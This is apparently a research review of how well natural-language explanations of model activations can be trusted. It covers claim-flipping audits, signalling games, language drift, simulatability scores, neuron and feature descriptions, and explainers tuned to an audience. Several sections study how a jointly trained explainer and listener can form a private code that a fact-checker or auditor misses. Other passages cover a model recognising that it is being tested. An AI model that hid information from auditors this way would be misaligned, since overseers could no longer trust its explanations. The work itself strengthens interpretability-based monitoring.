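The listener's cosine score may also discard useful information. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output, and it distinguished original explanations from cosmetically altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine score. Nobody has yet tried the classifier on the falsified claims.

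The experiment also doesn't show how well a reader could choose between explanations. The original explanation was both the message and the correct answer, so anyone who had read it could have found the match. Denamganaï gave the listener the activation instead, so the experiment tests whether the reconstruction is evidence for what the explanation claims.

When Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only the explanations from four released autoencoders, it did well on some questions about the source text. It answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly, on features such as topic and tense, and picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Explanations can evidently help a reader reject many wrong answers. A false claim is harder to reject when the explanation itself makes it and it differs from the truth only in a detail.

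### Flipping claims one at a time

Dingeto's audit, which replaced specific claims one at a time, avoids the assumption that the original claims are true. Its measure is the drop in the reconstruction score:

$$\Delta r(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c}).$$

Here $z$ is the original explanation, $z_{\neg c}$ is the version in which claim $c$ has changed, and $r$ is a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance and 1 when the copy is perfect. The unedited explanations scored 0.84. A claim counts as affecting the reconstruction if changing it lowers the score by more than some threshold. The share of the 1,517 claims that do so depends on the threshold, but it is low throughout:

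| Threshold | Claims that affected the reconstruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

This fits the line-up results. An increase of 0.06 degrees lowers Denamganaï's cosine by about 0.0004. That is far less than the smallest threshold here, although the two scores aren't quite on the same scale.

The results of such an audit depend heavily on how the edits are worded. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases and often rewrote the surrounding words too. The extra changes made about seven times as many claims seem to affect the reconstruction. The figures in the table are based on another model's edits, 99.3% of which were valid.

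These figures are lower bounds, because the method detected only 28% of known topics in Dingeto's control. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%, but this is only a rough estimate, since detecting a topic differs from detecting a specific claim. Repetition could also cause the method to miss some claims. If an explanation mentions trademarks, brand names and registration, and only one of them is changed, the reconstructor can still produce a similar result from the other two.

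When Dingeto masked all the content words in the explanations, the reconstruction kept only 4% of its score, so the words clearly matter collectively. The reconstructor needs the general subject of the text, which many words convey, but it usually doesn't need any particular fact.

### Claims that the transcript can't settle

Denamganaï's experiment used one released autoencoder, and nobody has repeated it on a larger one. A larger autoencoder might be more sensitive to single facts, particularly if its activations retain more of them. The experiment also used false claims that another model produced by editing. False claims that a verbalizer invents unprompted may fit the activation better or worse than these.

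Both audits tested claims about the text the model was processing, and a monitor could check those claims by reading the transcript. Auditors mostly want explanations for what they can't determine from a transcript, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld's argument is also strongest here, because their characterizing clauses are claims that a transcript can't verify.

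Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly. Explanations of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test more often when the activations came from test transcripts than when they came from real use. These mentions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, less frequent when they steered it away, and generally less frequent when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represented artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark would change in the same way, even if the model didn't believe it was being tested.

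Claims about a model's intentions might be harder to verify than claims about trademarks, or easier if intentions leave a larger trace in the activation. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the model's internal state because they caused it. Denamganaï suggests steering a model into two different states while keeping the transcript identical. A monitor with only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling the states apart, so any better accuracy would have to come from the activation.

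## Can an explainer and its listener end up with a private code?

An explainer and a listener that trained together, as a verbalizer and its reconstructor do, may use words differently from everyone else. An auditor who finds a false sentence in the explanation will usually assume that the explainer got something wrong, but this difference in usage could also account for it.

Lewis's signalling games are the simplest setting in which an explainer and its listener can end up with a private code. The smallest version has two states and two signals, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) explains. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be red or blue, and only the sender can see it. The sender says "red" or "blue", and the receiver presses a red or a blue button.

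| Sender's word for a red lamp / a blue lamp | Receiver's button after "red" / after "blue" | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| "red" / "blue" | red / blue | 100% |
| "blue" / "red" | blue / red | 100% |
| "blue" / "red" | red / blue | 0% |
| "red" / "red" | red / red | 50% |

In the pair with swapped words, the sender never says anything true in English, but the receiver always presses the right button. If an ordinary English speaker replaces the receiver, they press the wrong button every time. The original receiver also presses the wrong button every time if the sender starts using English correctly, so neither player gains by changing alone.

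The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", and gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, where driving on the left would work just as well if everybody did it. Skyrms's *Signals* studies what happens when successful strategies spread gradually. In simple games like this one, almost every starting point leads to one of the two perfect arrangements, and because they are equally good, the starting point determines which. An explainer that has learned English starts very close to the ordinary arrangement, so it need not end up anywhere else.

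### Why relabelling leaves the reward unchanged

The same reasoning works for any number of targets and messages. Let $T$ be the target, $M$ the speaker's message, and $f$ a one-to-one relabelling, so that no two messages receive the same new form. The mutual information between target and message measures how much the message reveals about the target:

$$I(T;M)=\sum_{t,m}p(t,m)\log\frac{p(t,m)}{p(t)\,p(m)}.$$

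Suppose the speaker now sends $f(m)$ wherever it used to send $m$. Then $f(m)$ occurs exactly as often as $m$ did, both overall and together with each target $t$. Every term in the sum keeps its value and only its label changes, so

$$I(T;f(M))=I(T;M).$$

The listener can undo the relabelling. If it used to respond to $m$ with the action $g(m)$, it can now respond to a message $m'$ with $g(f^{-1}(m'))$. Each target then leads to the same action as before, so any reward that depends only on the target and the action stays the same.

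The relabelling can apply to whole sentences as well as words. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives the imaginary example of two models that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

The proof assumes that the listener adapts, so it doesn't apply to a fixed listener, who would misunderstand the new messages. It also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the wording. Adding a reward term that favours natural text would discourage some relabellings, but not swapping "Cornell" and "Berkeley", which leaves the English about as fluent as before.

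The proof shows only that success at the task gives a pair no reason to keep to English, not that the pair will drift. Merely swapping the meanings of "red" and "blue" doesn't increase the reward, but other changes do, because English wasn't designed for the task. Vered and colleagues mention that "field" could come to mean giraffes near a tree. If a captioner sees many such scenes, using one word for them leaves room in the caption for other details, which increases the reward.

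### Language drift in earlier systems

Researchers call this kind of departure from ordinary usage "language drift". Lee, Cho and Kiela measured it with a translation game. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together on image captions. They rewarded the first model according to the probability the second model assigned to the correct German, and never used the correct English in this training.

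The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Training | French to English | French to German, via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German-writing model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both trained, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

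When both models trained freely, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. In one run, the English-writing model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. For a picture of a child on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The other model translated this into a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock.

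However, about three-quarters of the improvement in German also appeared when the English didn't change at all. The pairs that kept closer to English produced better German than the pair that drifted freely. Success in this game didn't require drift, and the free pair seems to have reached a worse solution than it could have found.

Much of the damage was to grammar. Lee and colleagues broke the results down by part of speech and found that the free model produced the right nouns about as often as the model with the fluency reward (38% and 39%) but did much worse on small words. The fall in BLEU therefore overstates how many meanings changed. The fluency reward made swaps like "punk" rarer, and Lee and colleagues saw none once they also rewarded English that matched the picture. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar trade-off in the same game with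 a different learning method, which gained 11.32 points in German and lost 10.2 in English.

Vered and colleagues' results suggest that much of the drift can come from changes in the listener. They compared their jointly trained captioner with Luo and colleagues' captioner, whose listener stays fixed. At the same level of similarity to human captions, the joint listener ranked the right image in its top ten out of 5,000 in 86.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for the fixed listener. People benefited far less, picking the right image from a similar pair 75% of the time with the joint captions and 72% with the fixed-listener captions, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 images. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because people chose between two images while the listeners searched 5,000.

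In another test, Vered and colleagues froze Luo and colleagues' captioner and trained only the listener, whose top-ten success rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. Training both together raised it to 86.2%. Well over half of the gain therefore came from the listener learning one captioner's habits, which people who read the captions had not been trained to do.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divide drift into three kinds. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, which they measure by the probability a language model assigns to the message. In semantic drift, the message stops being literally true of the target, as when one of their speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree" and apparently meant the ground. They measure this by the probability a captioning model assigns to the message given the picture.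 In pragmatic drift, people interpret a message differently from how the speaker's training partner does. They measure this by subtracting people's success rate from the partner's.

Their speakers described clip-art scenes of two children, and the listener had to choose between the target and one distractor. The table shows results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

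| Speaker | Training partner correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented its own language from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Ordinary captioner | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on listener success | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original style | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and listener success at once | 94% | 71% |

The speaker that invented its own language did best with its partner but no better than chance with people. All three captioners trained on listener success helped their partners more than the ordinary captioner did, but helped people less.

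The researchers then removed structural and semantic drift by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption, the partner was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed how both models processed the pictures, the partner improved to 96% and people fell to 88%. Chance may explain some of the small drop for people, but the partner had clearly learned to get something from the captions that people didn't.

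In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which picture was meant, but the speaker's partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Such agreements are possible because a choice among five captions can carry up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits, more than the one bit needed to tell two pictures apart. A private code therefore doesn't need any false statements, and a fact-checker could approve every caption without noticing it.

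### False words that carry information

With a real autoencoder, it is hard to tell what each word of an explanation conveys to the reconstructor. Dingeto therefore built a miniature one in which the truth of every claim was known. A small model read stories made from a template, each with a name, place, object, activity and ending drawn from lists of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation couldn't contain the last two. The verbalizer still had to state all five, because it had first learned from descriptions of whole stories.

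In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. It still scored 0.94 on reconstruction, where 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one word at a time and measured how much the score fell.

| | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
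| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Similar cases appeared in all five runs of standard training, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. Where they occurred, the share of words the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true words.

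A false word can help the reconstructor without being part of a private code. "Sejong", for example, might help by suggesting some Joseon king. To tell the difference, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of words that mattered fell from between 53% and 89% with the original partner to between 8% and 23% with the independent reconstructor. True words that had mattered before still did, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at the task. The results were much the same when the new reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different phrasing and word order.

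### Rewording full-size explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in their Claude autoencoders by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relied on hidden features of the wording, rewriting should remove them and FVE should fall sharply. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow over training.

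Two other rewrites did much more damage. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Both take out information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard the loss as clear evidence of a code. The coherence result is hard to interpret, though, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, and the rewrite may have removed false claims that were helping the reconstructor.

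Denamganaï expected to find a private code in the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B but mostly didn't. Denamganaï used a model not involved in the autoencoder's training to reword explanations of 60 conversations, aiming to keep every claim. The rewording moved the reconstruction by a median of 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to word order than to word choice, much as a reader of English would be. Dingeto found the same pattern in the same autoencoder using a different scale, with paraphrases keeping 89% of the reconstruction score and shuffled explanations keeping 37%.

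Some losses were much larger than the median. One rewording in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, even though a judge model had found no change in meaning, and Denamganaï couldn't identify these cases by reading them. For the same amount of changed text, the outside model's rewordings also did about 7 percentage points more damage than replacement words that the verbalizer itself considered likely. That difference is only just statistically significant, but it could reflect a small element of private convention. The outside model and the verbalizer are also both Qwen models, so they may share habits of wording that people don't.

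Rewording can also miss an important type of code, in which words take on new meanings. Suppose a pair uses "red" for blue things. A paraphraser might change "red" to "crimson", and a French translator would write *rouge*. A reconstructor that began as a language model treats these words as near-synonyms, so it may well read them all as blue, and the test would miss the code. In Dingeto's stories, "looking glass" might have worked about as well as "mirror". Rewording wouldn't expose a code like the one about Mike's hat either, because a paraphrase states the same facts. Passing these tests is therefore good evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes that change what words mean.

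Other results make widespread changes of meaning unlikely. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" made Claude write about mice, which probably wouldn't have happened if the pair used "mouse" to mean something else. Lek and colleagues' judge model hadn't trained with any of the autoencoders, yet it could learn a lot from their explanations. But a code that affected only a few details could have gone unnoticed.

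### Why the miniature and full-size results differ

Dingeto's template made the verbalizer choose an activity and an ending even when it had no accurate information about them. With eight options for each, every explanation included 6 bits (64 combinations) that could match the activation only by luck. Training could turn those choices into a private code. Full-size verbalizers also guess at details, but they write freely, so they can convey what the activation contains in many true and ordinary ways.

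The small vocabulary probably also made new meanings easier to establish. The main set of stories used only 60 words for its facts, and each appeared many times in training. Changing a word's meaning is harder in open-ended text, because the reconstructor also has to interpret the surrounding text.

The reconstructors also had different starting points. In a full-size autoencoder, the reconstructor is a copy of the target model, so a text about trademarks already produces something like the target's activations for trademarks. Dingeto's reconstructor was a separate language model that had to learn how the small story-reading model represented a forest, so the word "forest" began with less of an advantage over "market" as a description of that representation.

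An experiment between these extremes suggests that the template matters more than the artificial stories. Dingeto trained another autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, but kept a template with a limited vocabulary. At the most lenient threshold, 48% of the words in its explanations affected the reconstruction, and only 6% were true. Dingeto measured this effect with the pair's own reconstructor, so some of the false words may have helped any reader.

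The amount of training may also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably produce a code, though they haven't seen one in their finished autoencoders. The disagreement may also come partly from the tests, since a rewording test could miss a code that an independent reconstructor would expose. Researchers could settle this by scoring a full-size verbalizer's explanations with a reconstructor that had never trained on them, and checking which false claims no longer improved the reconstruction.

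### False, or in another language?

If the meaning of a signal is just the convention a pair settles into, as Lewis thought, a sender who calls a red lamp "blue" isn't saying anything false, because "blue" means red in that pair's language. Similarly, the label "Gift" on a bottle of poison is a true warning in German, where *Gift* means poison. An English speaker who expects a present has mistaken German for English.

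This defence works best when there is a stable translation. If a model wrote "punk" for every child and for nothing else, we could read "punk" as "child" and its sentences would be true. But Lee and colleagues' model used "punk" in fewer than half of the cases. In Dingeto's story, "market" may not stand for "forest" or anything else English has a word for, because it only has to move the reconstruction in a useful direction. "Paint" can't have reported the character's activity, because the story hadn't reached that activity yet. Words like these can carry information without making a claim that anyone could translate and check.

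Even a perfect dictionary of the pair's code would help only people who had it. The reconstructor has learned the code and recovers the right activation, but an auditor has no reason to read the explanation as anything but ordinary English and concludes that Mia was at a market. The explanation is false for the auditor's purposes, whatever it means to the reconstructor.

The difference still matters to anyone who wants to correct the explainer, because the listener depends on a coded word, unlike most invented details. If the explainer replaces the coded word "market" with the true word "forest", the reconstruction gets worse until the reconstructor learns the ordinary meaning. Until then, the reward for listener success discourages the true word.

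## If an explanation lets a reader predict a model, is it true of the model?

Evaluators can rule out most private codes by testing an explanation on a reader who never trained with the explainer. If the explanation helps that reader predict a model better, it seems to have conveyed something true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* bases its definition of faithfulness on this idea, so an explanation is more faithful the more it improves a reader's predictions about similar questions.

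A good argument for this view is that a claim about why a model made one decision has consequences for its other decisions. If a model diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, it will probably answer differently about a younger patient with the same symptoms. A reader who knows that age mattered will expect the change, but one who believes a false reason may not.

The definition also has a practical advantage, because a test based on prediction doesn't require the model to follow a misleading hint. Many earlier tests planted such a hint, for example a professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. As models improve, they follow these hints less often, so the tests have less to detect.

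### How much explanations help

The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the benefit in four steps:

1. A model answers a question about a real record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another real record that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first answer. It predicts the first model's answer about the other record, once without the explanation and once with it.
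4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the first model actually gives.

They report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

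The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. By dataset, the NSG ranged from 6.0% for dilemmas about whether a car should swerve to 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

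No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%. The model's explanations reached 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one of the driving dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that with equal numbers at risk it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

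This explanation, like the one that mentioned only the applicant's short credit history, would have passed a forward simulation test, because its stated principle led to a wrong prediction only when the question changed.

### Explanations that leak the answer

An explanation can also make a decision predictable by revealing it. In forward simulation, "The model rejected this application" lets a reader predict the decision perfectly without explaining it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this problem because the predictor knows the first answer in both conditions and the explainer hasn't seen the second record. But leaks are harder to notice when the explanation consists of words or pixels from the input.

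Treviso and Martins anticipated such leaks in their game, in which a layperson guesses a classifier's output from a few words of its input. They also trained an explainer and a machine layperson together. Without restrictions, the pair could learn a trivial code, such as passing on "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one. To prevent this, they banned such common words, hid the classifier's output from the explainer most of the time, and added a penalty to make the explainer take account of the classifier's internal state.

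They then gave the same words to people. The table shows how often each kind of layperson matched the classifier, in samples of 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The layperson saw one sentence in full and a few words from the other.

| Explainer | Reviews: machine | Reviews: people | Pairs: machine | Pairs: people |
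|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the words the classifier attended to most | 93.0% | 89.3% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Trained jointly with the machine layperson | 98.5% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 58.0% |

Joint training helped both people and the machine with the reviews, probably because a word like "awful" means the same to both. With the sentence pairs, it made the machine much more successful and people less successful. Despite the restrictions, the machine had apparently learned to get information from the choice of words beyond their ordinary meanings.

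Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, worked out how a choice can carry the answer. They studied systems in which a selector reveals a few features of an input and a predictor, trained alongside it, guesses the label from those features. Consider a selector that may reveal one pixel of a photograph of a cat or a dog:

1. The selector sees the whole photograph and recognises a cat.
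2. It reveals the top-left pixel. For a dog, it would have revealed the bottom-right one.
3. The predictor has learned that a revealed top-left pixel goes with cats, so it answers "cat".

Both pixels may show only background. The selector makes the decision itself and encodes it in the pixel's position, yet the explanation presents that pixel as the important part of the photograph. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough for this when the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. If training also penalises revealing more features, the best solution for the pair never reveals more than one.

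On images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X revealed one pixel per image, and its own predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, almost as often as a model that saw the whole image (97.8%). Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, which was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

They had trained this evaluator on randomly chosen pixels. A random choice carries no message, so the evaluator could learn only what the pixels themselves show. An evaluator trained on the selector's own choices would have learned the code and missed the problem, even if it was a different model from the original listener.

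Selected features can also be relevant and still leave out the reason for a decision. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's prospects. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can reveal only the heart imaging for one patient and only the X-ray for another, and its predictor will infer the troponin result from which one it received. A doctor who reads the explanation never learns that troponin mattered. In artificial datasets where one feature similarly determined which others mattered, jointly trained selectors revealed that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

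When Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor on random selections instead, the selector always revealed the deciding feature. On the digits, the independent evaluator was right 86.7% of the time when given the pixels this selector chose. Two radiologists also clearly preferred its explanations of 50 chest X-rays.

An independent evaluator can catch an arbitrary code but may miss a selective choice of evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that encode a prediction in words chosen by how strongly the data associate them with each label. With ten words per film review, the evaluator recovered the label 83.7% of the time, so the explanations passed the check. If a classifier had labeled a review negative because of the director's name, an explainer could still select "dull" and "tedious" from that review, and a reader would predict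 the negative label.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also use prediction to score descriptions of a model's parts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe what makes each neuron in a version of GPT-2 fire. A simulator then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 reached at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that even these might fail on unusual texts because they may describe only a correlation.

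Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how easily a wrong description can get a perfect score. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random. The description can lose marks only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

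$$1-(1-p)^5,$$

which is about 0.5% when one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001". Half of the description is false, and the test would almost never detect it.

Huang and colleagues therefore chose test cases from the descriptions. For 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, they had a model list words and phrases that fitted each neuron's description and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on only 64% of these. The researchers also collected sentences on which the neurons fired, and the descriptions covered only 50% of those. One neuron described as responding to days of the week didn't fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

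Accuracy on this test had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, partly because all 300 neurons had high original scores, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than a score of 0.8.

More recent work mostly describes features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions. In detection scoring, a reader gets a description and a set of excerpts and tries to pick out the ones that activate the feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows a common version of this test, in which the excerpts that don't activate the feature are random.

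When the non-activating excerpts in a test are chosen at random, a description can do well by naming only the general subject. Suppose a feature fires mostly on the word "appeal" in legal texts, and a test has 50 excerpts that activate it and 50 random ones that don't. The description "legal text" fits all 50 activating excerpts. If only one of the random excerpts is legal, a reader who relies on this description judges 99 of the 100 excerpts correctly. The narrower description "the word 'appeal' in legal text" might miss ten excerpts in which the feature fires on a related word, so the reader would judge only 90 correctly.

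If the 50 excerpts without activation all come from legal texts too, "legal text" scores 50, no better than guessing, while the narrower description still scores 90. These harder examples reverse the ranking, even though the feature and the descriptions are unchanged. Similar distractors have a comparable effect in captioning.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of test on real features. Their harder examples were excerpts in which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones trained after removing the direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. One language model described the 100 features that mattered most to each model's performance, and a second, the reader, tried to detect those features from the descriptions. The score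 is the probability that the reader ranks an activating excerpt above an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model under study | Random: ordinary | Random: modified | Harder: ordinary | Harder: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.581 |

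For GPT-2 and Qwen, the modified autoencoder scores higher on random examples and very slightly lower on harder ones. Across all eight models and both choices of describer, the order reversed in three of 16 comparisons, each time by less than 0.02. Delisle and Tan give no margins of error for the harder test, so these reversals could be due to chance. The general decline on harder examples is clearer, since 31 of the 32 scores for these features fell. A clear lead on random examples, such as the modified autoencoder's 0.11 for Qwen, can also disappear on harder ones.

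A low score on the harder test doesn't mean a description is false, because "legal text" does apply whenever the example feature fires. But the high score on the easier test is evidence only that the description names the right subject, not that any finer claim in it is true.

These scores have other weaknesses besides random examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on new passages that a model had written to activate them. Eight features had interpretability scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, though the format of the passages may explain three of these cases. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues studied image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) and found that only two of the measures they evaluated, including their own, could reliably tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A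 measure that can't tell them apart is unlikely to show whether a description captures something the autoencoder has learned.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers an alternative that avoids written descriptions. A model is given five excerpts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. That excerpt always comes from those that activate other features. Success shows that the feature follows a recognisable pattern, but it doesn't show whether a particular description of that pattern is correct.

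### Predictions that need no access to the model

An explanation of an activation can contain correct answers that did not come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which one language model, the reader, answers questions about the activations of another, the target. In a typical test, the target processes a text that mentions a country. The reader receives the resulting activations and has to name the country's currency.

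Li and colleagues gave the reader the original text instead of the activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the reader to interpret activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into it without extra training.

| What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, through Latent Interpretation Tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
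| An activation, through Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text and the question | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, access to the activations gave the reader no advantage, though the tuned Llama reader did significantly better than the text-only one on questions about athletes' sports and positions. But these tests mostly can't distinguish a method that reveals knowledge stored in the target model from one that recovers the input text and answers using knowledge stored in the reader.

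That second route is feasible. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This model did about as well as the tuned reader on most kinds of fact. When the reader had knowledge the target model lacked, it answered from that knowledge. If it answers "dollar" about a model that has never learned the currency of the United States, the answer is true of the world but false as a report of the target model's knowledge.

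A test should therefore include a reader who sees everything except the explanation. The explanations in Bazzani and Mossing's study passed a check of this kind because they were more useful than the text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes the same comparison in the NSG.

But the comparison doesn't show that an explanation draws on the model's internal workings, because a plausible argument for the first answer might help the predictor no matter which model wrote it. So the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

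| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically reliable, but the borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though their writers had no access to the model.

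An explanation borrowed from one model may still be true of another, because models that learned from similar data may weigh a patient's age and cholesterol in similar ways. But most of the NSG measures how well an explanation captures reasoning that many models share. A high NSG should therefore give little reassurance to an auditor who is worried about something peculiar to one model, such as a hidden preference.

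### Explanations tuned to an audience

A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, so some researchers now train explainers for particular audiences. The method that Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, propose for image classifiers draws on the Rational Speech Act model. Their explainer produces a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "edema: present" or "pneumothorax: absent" for a chest X-ray. A listener reads the list without seeing the image and guesses the classifier's prediction. Teneggi and colleagues rank the candidate lists by

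$$\text{fidelity}(u,x)+\alpha\,P_L(\hat y\mid u).$$

Here $u$ is the list, $x$ is the image and $\hat y$ is the classifier's prediction. $P_L$ is the probability the listener assigns to that prediction after reading the list, and $\alpha$ sets how much this probability counts. Fidelity is the share of claims that match annotations of the image, which come from experts or another model. A separate weight can reduce the credit for correct claims that something is absent. The explainer learns to prefer the higher-ranked lists, the listener then learns from the explainer's new lists, and the two steps repeat.

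This method's fidelity term checks truth directly, which most rewards for listener success don't do. But the explainer can still score higher by including a false claim. Suppose one list has four true claims and leaves the listener 50% sure of the right prediction. Another has three true claims and a false one, all about things that are present, and makes the listener 90% sure. Their scores are $1+0.5\alpha$ and $0.75+0.9\alpha$, so the list with the false claim ranks higher when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.625.

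Even a list with perfect fidelity may be wrong about the classifier, because the annotations describe the image, not how the classifier reached its output. Imagine a classifier that detects lung disease by recognising a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If most of that hospital's patients have edema, "edema: present" can be true of the X-ray and lead the listener to the right prediction. The score would not reward mentioning the label, and the vocabulary of medical findings has no word for it.

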